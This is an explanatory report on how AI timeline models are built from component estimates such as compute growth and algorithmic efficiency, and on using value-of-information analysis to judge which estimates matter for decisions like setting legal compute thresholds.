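# Which components of AI timeline models change governance and safety decisions

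## How AI timeline models are built from component estimates

An AI timeline model is a calculation that forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as when AI systems could do all the programming at a leading AI company. Its output is an arrival date, given as a single year or, more often, as a range of years with a probability for each. Its inputs, called component estimates, are estimates of more basic quantities, such as how much money companies spend on computing and how much computing a dollar buys. Most public argument is about the arrival date, but the component estimates are also useful on their own. A legislator deciding how large an AI model must be before safety duties apply needs to know how fast AI models are growing, but does not need a view on when one will match a human scientist.

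The best-known timeline models start from computing power. To train an AI model, a developer feeds it a huge body of text and other material and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each portion. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts.

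Forecasters like training compute partly because increasing it has reliably produced better models, and partly because it has a standard unit. Algorithms and data, which the same review lists as the other drivers of progress, have no such unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, makes this point in its guide to researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast.

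### Money, chips, algorithms and data

Training compute is itself the product of two components, spending and hardware price-performance. Spending is what developers and their investors are willing to pay for training runs, chips and data centres. Hardware price-performance is the number of calculations that a dollar of chips delivers, and how fast that number rises.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs (those for the most capable models of their time) grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. That is close to Epoch's separate estimate of 5-fold, though perhaps partly by luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend only in 2023. Higher spending accounts for about 1.8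 doublings of training compute a year, and better chips for about 0.6.

The cost of one training run is only part of what a company pays for computing, which also includes experiments and running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. A company's research compute share is the fraction of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable, and the company can raise it without buying more chips.

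Algorithmic efficiency is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. It is the component that forecasters know least about. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. He also thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data and rather little from new algorithms, which makes the term "algorithmic efficiency" a bit misleading. How to measure the rate is a separate question, and the answer matters a good deal for laws that use compute as a criterion.

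Another component is the data stock, the amount of usable human-written text and other material available for training. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Epoch AI estimates the stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Timeline models tend to omit this component or include it in algorithmic efficiency, on the assumption that data will improve in step with everything else, which would be wrong if there were a real shortage.

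### Effective compute and the requirement

Suppose researchers find a way to reach last year's capability with a tenth of the calculations. A developer with an unchanged budget is then as well off as one who kept the old methods and got ten times the computing power. Forecasters express this as effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Written out in full,

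**effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency**

A compute-based timeline model projects the right-hand side forward and compares it with a requirement, an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone takes. The arrival date is the year the projection reaches the requirement.

One year of growth shows how the components combine. In this example, a developer spends $100 million on a training run and gets 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both inputs are invented round numbers, but the total is about right for a very large run. A year later, at Epoch's rates, the developer spends $350 million and gets 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so the new run uses 5.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold over the same year, matching the new run with the first year's algorithms would take 5.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore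 grown about 50-fold. With Ho's low figure for algorithmic efficiency, it would have grown about tenfold, and with his high figure, about 260-fold.

If growth continues at a constant factor *g* per year, from effective compute *E* today to a requirement *R*, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(R/E)}{\log g}$$

If the milestone needs 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the first run, the wait is 2.3 years at 50-fold annual growth and nearly four years at tenfold. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, mistakes about the requirement change the result surprisingly little. A requirement a thousand times larger adds less than two years at the 50-fold rate. Mistakes about the growth rate matter much more when the requirement is far above the first run, which is roughly what went wrong with the first of the modern models.

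### Where the requirement comes from

Cotra estimated *R* in her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The question about the brain can be read in several ways, so she used six readings, which she called anchors. By Epoch AI's account, the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32 comes to about 10²⁸ FLOP, after her adjustments, and that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. An anchor that takes its model size from the human genome gives 10³³ FLOP. The remaining three assume a neural network with the brain's processing power, and differ in how much data it takes to tell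 whether a change to the network has helped. They give about 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP, and Cotra gave them a combined weight of 65%. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

She projected steady trends for the other side of the comparison. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and the price of a calculation would halve every two and a half. Spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

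That now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviewed each component, drawing on John Crox's comparison with Epoch's later data. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%. Total effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected. The model required effective compute to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress component. The anchors drew a lot of criticism but hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

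The compute requirement can also be estimated without reference to the brain. Epoch AI's 2023 "Direct Approach" estimated how much training compute a language model would need before a reader could no longer tell its scientific papers from a human's. Combined with projections of the same components, this estimate gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, according to *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' walk-through of the method. But this model also depends on unmeasured quantities, such as how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one at recognizing the machine's writing.

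Newer timeline models mostly base their requirement on AI performance, particularly the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January the leading model on METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. METR's later report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), uses new, harder tasks and reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

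The *AI Futures Model* (2025) derives a compute requirement from the trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates the trend to the length of task at which a company would no longer need human programmers, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. It then estimates how much effective compute corresponds to that time horizon. The model therefore still includes compute, spending and algorithms, but it uses a trend in measured performance instead of an analogy with biology.

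The weak point is the choice of the final time horizon and of the curve that leads to it. The required horizon might be a month-long task or one that takes many years. By August 2026 the group had also become uneasy about this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, Daniel Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took 20 as the level of an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. All the methods gave fairly similar dates, which is mildly reassuring.

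### When AI speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, the components grow independently of what AI can do. Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model (2023) sets the compute requirement the same way but drops this assumption. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in software and chip research, so algorithms and hardware improve faster and make AI more capable still. Spending also accelerates as the payoff gets closer. The central new estimate is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap was a factor of 10,000. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's original result was 2040, and newer data on compute and algorithms moves it to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

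The AI Futures Model divides this feedback into stages. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes after the Automated Coder and also matches the best human at choosing what to investigate, a skill the group calls research taste. The time between the two stages depends partly on computing power for experiments, because even a company with unlimited programmers has to wait for its tests to run. These modelling choices have large effects on the forecasts. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, and the group attributes more of that change to better modelling of automation than to new evidence.

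This model is hard to check because it has 33 parameters, by Thomas Kwa's count. His *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents an alternative with eight. Kwa leaves out the time horizon because, in the larger model, the parameter that controls whether it grows faster than exponentially can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In his version, effective compute is compute times software efficiency, and the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of them, people can put twice the effort into each of the others. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much harder new ideas are to find. The share never reaches 100%, so the model uses 99% as its milestone, with a median date of 2032. Kwa describes the parameters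 as basically educated guesses.

Kwa guesses that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which is about half the figure on Epoch's dashboard for growth in training compute. His number is close to Epoch's figure for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which grows 2.5-fold a year. A training run that grows fivefold a year while chip supply grows 2.5-fold must roughly double its share of the supply every year, and that can't continue for long. "Growth in compute" can therefore mean either of two quite different rates, and which one matters may depend on the decision.

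The feedback now appears in estimates of current progress as well as in projections. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

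The four models forecast different events, so 2050, 2040, 2028 and 2032 are not rival answers to one question. The components compare more easily.

| Component | Current round figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier models | 5× a year | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Spending, per frontier training run | 3.5× a year | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.5× a year | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
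| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× a year (80% range 2× to 50×) | Epoch AI, February 2026 |
| Data stock | 300 trillion tokens | Epoch AI's estimate, from Longterm Wiki, undated |
| Time horizon | doubles every 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 |
| Pace of AI research because of AI | 1.7× the historical pace | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

The estimate for growth in algorithmic efficiency is the least reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study, and METR's simpler model uses 5.

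### The same date, different decisions

Forecasters who disagree about the arrival date can still agree about policy. If two forecasters both expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but one accepts Cotra's lowest anchor and the other her highest, their compute requirements differ by a factor of 10^13 and their arrival dates by 23 years. Real forecasters can also be this far apart. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and his co-author Eli Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. A compute threshold is the level of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. If the two hypothetical forecasters agree on how fast training runs are growing, they will choose the same threshold to cover about ten companies in two years' time, whatever their arrival dates.

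Conversely, forecasters who expect the same arrival date can have good reason to give a government different advice. Two other forecasters agree that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that the milestone requires 10,000 times more of it, so both expect it in four years. One attributes the growth to a fivefold annual rise in training compute and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The other thinks training compute doubles and efficiency rises fivefold. If the government froze the size of training runs, only the efficiency gains would continue. The first forecaster would then expect the milestone in about thirteen years, and the second in less than six.

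Even this example oversimplifies by treating the components as independent. Ho describes experiments in which some of the most valuable algorithmic improvements helped mainly at large scale. If that holds for frontier models, a freeze on training runs would also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the second forecaster would have to reconsider the advice even though the forecast date would not change.

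## How to test whether an estimate can change a decision

An estimate can change a decision only if different values of it would make different options best. That sounds obvious, but people often rank the inputs to a timeline model by how far each one moves the arrival date, which is a different property. Decision analysts have a standard procedure for checking whether an estimate matters to a choice:

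1. Name the decision-maker and the options.
2. Say what each option would cost in each state of the world.
3. Find the break-even value, at which two options are equally good.
4. Judge how likely the true value is to lie on either side of it.
5. Compute how much better the decision would go, on average, if the decision-maker knew the true value first.
6. Subtract the cost and delay of finding out.

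Many discussions of AI policy never complete the first step, which is to name the options. Asking whether governments should worry about fast algorithmic progress leaves the options unstated. A good example of a question that includes them is whether the agency should fix its compute threshold for several years or review it every year.

### A choice between two rules

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator has to choose between a fixed compute threshold and one that the agency reviews yearly. If algorithmic efficiency improves slowly, the fixed threshold works well. If it improves fast, developers soon reach dangerous capabilities with training runs below the threshold. Yearly reviews prevent this, but they take up staff time and leave companies unsure of their duties, however fast algorithms improve. The regulator scores the losses on a common scale and thinks slow and fast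 progress are equally likely.

| | Slow progress (2× a year) | Fast progress (10× a year) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Reviewed rule | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With no further information, the regulator should choose the reviewed rule. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the fixed rule has an expected loss of 2 + 8*p*, which equals 5 when *p* is 0.375. A regulator who thinks fast progress is less likely than that should choose the fixed rule.

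The break-even point can also be a growth rate. Suppose the fixed rule's loss rises in a straight line, from 2 at twofold annual growth to 10 at tenfold. The break-even value is then fivefold a year. Two advisers who disagree about whether the true rate is eightfold or fiftyfold don't need to settle the question, because the reviewed rule is better at both rates. If they disagreed about whether it was fourfold or sixfold, the answer would determine which rule is better. Published estimates lie on both sides of fivefold, so the estimate would matter to a real regulator whose losses resembled these.

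The losses are judgements, and they can matter as much as the forecast. If the loss assigned to yearly reviews is 7 instead of 5, the fixed rule becomes the better choice at even odds.

### What it is worth to know

Suppose the regulator could learn the rate of progress before choosing. It would choose the fixed rule if progress was slow, losing 2, and the reviewed rule if progress was fast, losing 5. Its expected loss before learning the rate would be 3.5, compared with 5 without the information, so the information is worth 1.5. The whole gain comes from the slow case, where the regulator switches rules and saves 3. Learning that progress is fast would save nothing because the regulator would keep the reviewed rule.

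This quantity is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), worked out how to calculate it, along with the value of an imperfect sample and the net gain after paying for one. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information value theory* (1966). His example was a construction company bidding for a contract. Its managers don't know the lowest rival bid, and Howard calculated the most they should pay to find out. In terms of losses, the definition is

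$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[L(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\min_a L(a,\theta)\big]$$

Here *a* is an option, *θ* is the full set of uncertain inputs, *L* is the loss, and 𝔼 is an average over the decision-maker's probabilities. In the first term, the decision-maker picks one option and keeps it whatever happens. In the second, they learn the state of the world and then pick the best option for it.

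Most real decisions depend on several uncertain inputs, and a study usually informs only one or two of them. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one input, *φ*, while the others stay uncertain:

$$\text{EVPPI}(\varphi) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[L(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_\varphi\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\varphi}[L(a,\theta)]\big]$$

The extra average inside the second term covers everything the decision-maker still doesn't know after learning *φ*.

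Health economists made this calculation routine. Health services use models with dozens of uncertain inputs to decide whether to pay for treatments, and someone has to choose which inputs to study further. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) describes EVPPI as an upper limit on the health gains from a new study of the chosen inputs. Analysts have applied it to HIV vaccination in Thailand (*Is a HIV vaccine a viable option and at what price?*, 2011) and to cancer screening in Canada (*Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia*, 2016).

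Computing EVPPI directly requires nested simulations, which are usually too slow. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains a shortcut. The analyst runs the model several thousand times with inputs drawn from their probability distributions, then fits a curve for each option to show how the result varies with the input of interest. Some timeline models already draw their inputs this way, so they could supply most of what the method needs, but the analyst would still have to add a list of options with a loss attached to each.

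Real studies are imperfect and can be worth much less than the upper limit. Suppose a study identifies the true rate of progress 80% of the time. If it found slow progress, the chance of fast progress would fall to 20% and the fixed rule would have an expected loss of 3.6. If it found fast progress, the regulator would keep the reviewed rule and lose 5. The average loss is 4.3, so the study is worth 0.7, less than half the value of perfect information. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a finding of slow progress would leave the chance of fast progress at 40%, which is above the break-even point, and the regulator would still keep the reviewed rule.

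The last step is to subtract the cost of the study and the losses from delay. If the 80% study costs 0.3 and the months without a rule add a loss of 0.5, the regulator should choose now. Delay is a particular problem in AI because the quantity being studied may have changed by the time the study is finished.

The value of perfect information also depends on how likely the regulator initially thinks fast progress is. It peaks at almost 1.9 when that probability is 0.375, the break-even point, but is only 0.3 at a probability of 0.9, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several starting probabilities.

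### Moving the date without changing the choice

The regulator is also uncertain about how much effective compute it takes to automate AI research. This milestone falls in 2029 if the requirement is low and in 2036 if it is high, and nothing else in the regulator's timeline model moves the date as much. But the losses in the table depend on how quickly better algorithms make the threshold obsolete over the next few years, and they are the same for both requirements. The regulator would choose the reviewed rule whichever requirement it learned was correct, so the EVPPI of the compute requirement is zero.

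An earlier arrival date may raise the stakes, which can affect the research budget without changing which rule is better. Suppose a low requirement doubles every loss in the table. The reviewed rule is still better, at 10 against 12, so knowing the requirement is still worth nothing for choosing between rules. But learning the rate of algorithmic progress is now worth 3 instead of 1.5. If a perfect study of that rate costs 2, the regulator should pay for it when the milestone is close but not when it is distant.

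Timeline modellers usually do a different calculation, called sensitivity analysis, in which they vary one input at a time and see how the result changes. Thomas Kwa did this for his eight-parameter METR model, setting each parameter to different values while drawing the others from their ranges, and recording the median year of 99% automation of AI research. Two of the parameters changed that year the most.

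Two of the parameters in Kwa's model are diminishing returns to software research, or how much harder each efficiency improvement makes the next one to find, and the speed of automation, or how much effective compute has to grow before AI can do more of the work. Going from 50% to 73% automation might take anywhere from roughly a 4-fold to a 67-fold increase in effective compute. Even so, the median date stays before 2036 unless this step takes more than a 37-fold increase, and severe diminishing returns still give a median of 2034. The relative importance of researchers and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly in the model.

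Kwa's ranking of parameters is useful to anyone who wants a better forecast of the date. But a legislator setting a compute threshold needs to know how many large training runs there will be in two years, and neither of Kwa's top two parameters helps much to predict that. The growth of computing power matters a great deal to the legislator, but Kwa entered it as a single path with no range, so its uncertainty could not affect his ranking.

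Informal discussions of timelines also tend to rank uncertainties by how much they move the forecast date. A forum post, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, picks its questions because pessimistic answers to any two of them would push the author's median past 2040. One of the five is how much regulation and other friction will slow development. A regulator's decision partly determines the answer to that question, so the regulator can't treat it as a fact to discover before deciding.

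Jackson and colleagues distinguish between estimation problems, where someone wants an accurate number, and decision problems, where someone has to pick an option. Forecasting an arrival date is an estimation problem. The value of an input to such a problem is usually measured by how much knowing it would reduce the variance of the result, and Kwa's ranking is a similar but informal measure. Their example is a model of how many strokes a city would avoid by halving pollution from transport. The average estimate is 375 a year, with a 95% range of about 120 to 800, and the city adopts the policy only if it expects more than 500. Learning that the true figure was 200 would make the estimate much better, but the city still wouldn't adopt the policy.

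The two rankings can differ a lot. Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, computed both for a model comparing two cancer treatments, loosely based on a real one, with 21 uncertain inputs. The baseline rate at which the cancer returns ranked first in the sensitivity analysis, with 46% of the total variation, but its EVPPI was zero. The newer treatment was already 99.5% likely to be the better choice, and learning this rate alone could not change that choice. Only two inputs had an individual EVPPI above zero, and they ranked third and fourth in the sensitivity analysis.

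Learning those two inputs separately was worth 0.36 and 0.19 years of healthy life a year across all British patients, but learning them together was worth 2.41. Adding the baseline rate raised the total to about 3.5, close to the value of knowing everything. An input that is worthless by itself can be valuable in combination, because two surprises may together reverse a choice that neither would reverse alone. So it would be a mistake to discard a component of a timeline model after testing it only on its own.

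An estimate can be essential to a decision even when its value of information is zero, because value of information measures only how much resolving the remaining uncertainty would improve the decision. For example, forecasters broadly agree on how fast frontier training runs have been growing, so another study of past growth might do little to improve a legislator's choice of threshold. But a legislator who assumed no growth would choose a very bad one.

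### Choosing questions about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied value of information to AI on a larger scale. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), its researchers looked for the near-term events that would be most informative about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk, and the researchers turned these into 75 precise questions.

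Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all 75, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a shorter list for careful forecasts of about 20 minutes each. For every question, a forecaster estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers combined the answers into

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

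where *c* is the event, *U* is extinction, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. The researchers then divided each score by the highest that the forecaster could possibly reach, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen.

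They compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were not written to be informative about extinction, so some advantage was to be expected.

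The superforecasters and a separate group of experts who were more worried about AI ranked a question about revenue and one about an arrival date in opposite order. Among the superforecasters, whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030 scored 1.68% of the maximum, and whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 scored 0.14%. Among the experts, the revenue question scored 0.64% and the human-level AI question scored 4.19%. Each question had only four to eight respondents, and none of the differences between individual questions was significant. One person could also dominate an average. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was about AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from money, voting or travel. Its score came mainly from someone who thought this only 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1%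 to 10% if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may be focusing too much on AI capabilities and investment, compared with signs of actual harm or of failure to control AI systems. They may be right, but their method can't establish this, because it measures changes in belief and doesn't include the options a government has or the losses each could lead to. Suppose a safety policy is worth adopting whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25%. News that raised it to 0.5% would be very informative by McCaslin and colleagues' metric, but it wouldn't change the decision, because the policy was already worth adopting at 0.25%. To choose a policy using their scores, someone would still have to add the options and losses. Cook's value-of-information model for funders does this for spending on AI safety.

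### Did an estimate influence a past decision?

For decisions that governments and companies have already made, the evidence of whether an estimate affected them is mostly in documents, and it comes in three grades. The strongest is operative use, where the decision-maker writes the estimate, or a number derived from it, into the rule or plan itself. An invented example is a law that raises its compute threshold fivefold every year because training runs grow at that rate. The next is a stated reason. A regulator might leave the growth rate out of the law but cite it in an official explanation as the reason for reviewing the threshold yearly. The weakest is background citation. A government report might open with a chart of training compute, then recommend a testing programme without connecting the two.

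These grades describe what is written down, which is not quite the same as influence. An estimate influenced a decision if the decision-maker would have chosen differently had the estimate been different. Earlier drafts and records of rejected options can help show this. It also helps to know whether the choice changed when the estimate did, though a law may stay the same only because legislatures are slow.

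The most common error is to assume that a cited estimate influenced the decision. Policy writers cite many figures, partly to show they have done the reading, and a forecasting group can easily count each mention as a success. Even when an estimate is a stated reason for a decision, it may be one of several reasons, any of which would have been enough.

An estimate is harder to test when someone picked it to justify a choice already made. Suppose negotiators agree privately that a law should cover five particular companies, find a threshold that covers them, and then cite a growth trend to explain it. This looks like operative use, but the list of companies determined the number. Dates are often the best clue, since an estimate published after the first draft can't have produced the figure in that draft. Another clue is that a document cites only the highest or lowest of several well-known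 estimates without explaining why.

An official can also read a forecast, act on it and never mention it, so a missing citation is only weak evidence that an estimate had no effect. The break-even value gives a separate check. If the same option was best across the whole range of estimates that experts considered plausible at the time, better knowledge of the estimate would not have improved the choice, however prominently the document cites it. The estimate could still have influenced an official who misunderstood it.

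## How many models a compute threshold will cover

A compute threshold determines which models carry legal duties and therefore how large an office the government needs to enforce them. Both depend on how fast training compute grows. A threshold that covers four models today may cover more than a hundred in five years if the legislature does not raise it. Spending and hardware price-performance are the components of a timeline model that matter for setting the threshold, because they drive training compute.

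Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the usual case for regulating by compute. Training compute correlates with what a model can do, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Compute is still an imperfect proxy for risk, so Heim and Koessler recommend it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

### Where legislators drew the line

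The United States set the first of these thresholds in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The department estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. It needed the count because a US agency must analyse a rule's effect on small businesses unless it certifies that the effect will be insignificant. The department certified this because only rich technology companies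 could reach the thresholds.

This estimate had a practical use, but it covered only one point in time. The department expected the number of companies to rise as the technology advanced but gave no rate, and it added that later updates to the threshold might limit the increase. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before this forecast could be tested. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP.

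The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". Growth in computing is therefore a stated reason for the power to change the threshold, though the Commission gave no figure for that growth.

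California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The bill's findings give no reason for either figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which sounds like a request for the kind of estimate that timeline models contain.

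The successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It keeps the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but replaces the cost test with a revenue test, which splits developers into two tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each new model and report safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework and their risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The new figure seems to have come from bargaining, and the analysis gives no forecast to support it.

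The committee quoted a forecast that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. On those figures, a threshold set at the 2023 frontier would be about one hundredth of the frontier by 2026. But the committee cited the forecast only as background, to illustrate how fast the industry was moving, and never applied it to the bill's own threshold.

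New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes both as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. It also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make as it implements SB 53.

### How fast a fixed line falls behind

Suppose a legislature sets its line exactly at the size of the largest training run. If the largest runs grow by a factor *g* each year, the line is ten times below the frontier after

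$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log g}\ \text{years}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Two models provide a rough check. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the tenfold increase took 19 months.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in the same month that Google announced Gemini Ultra. At that point, the largest model had used about five times the Act's compute threshold. By July 2025, a month before the duties for providers took effect, the largest model had used about fifty times the threshold.

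Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2020 (90% interval). The tenfold gap opens in 20 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster rate, a difference few legislatures could make use of.

It is more useful to ask whether the growth will continue, which depends mostly on spending. At the component rates given earlier, the gap would take almost six years to open if spending on the largest runs stopped growing and chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year. It would take less than two years if chips stopped improving and spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year. A legislator who wants to know how long a threshold will last should therefore ask how long investors will keep paying for larger runs.

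### From distance to a count

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models an agency will have to deal with, which it can't infer from the distance between the compute threshold and the frontier.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many large models the world's AI computing supply could train. It assumes this supply grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend (6.3-fold). It assigns 40% of the supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. The paper divides the rest by model size, following a pattern that held fairly steadily from 2017 to 2023. In that period, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next factor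 of ten down used about 9%. A simulation then draws models of each size until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute used in the largest training run from investment, chip price-performance and the length of training. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, and that the number of notable models will grow 18% a year. It also includes a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one, in which the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

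| By the end of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

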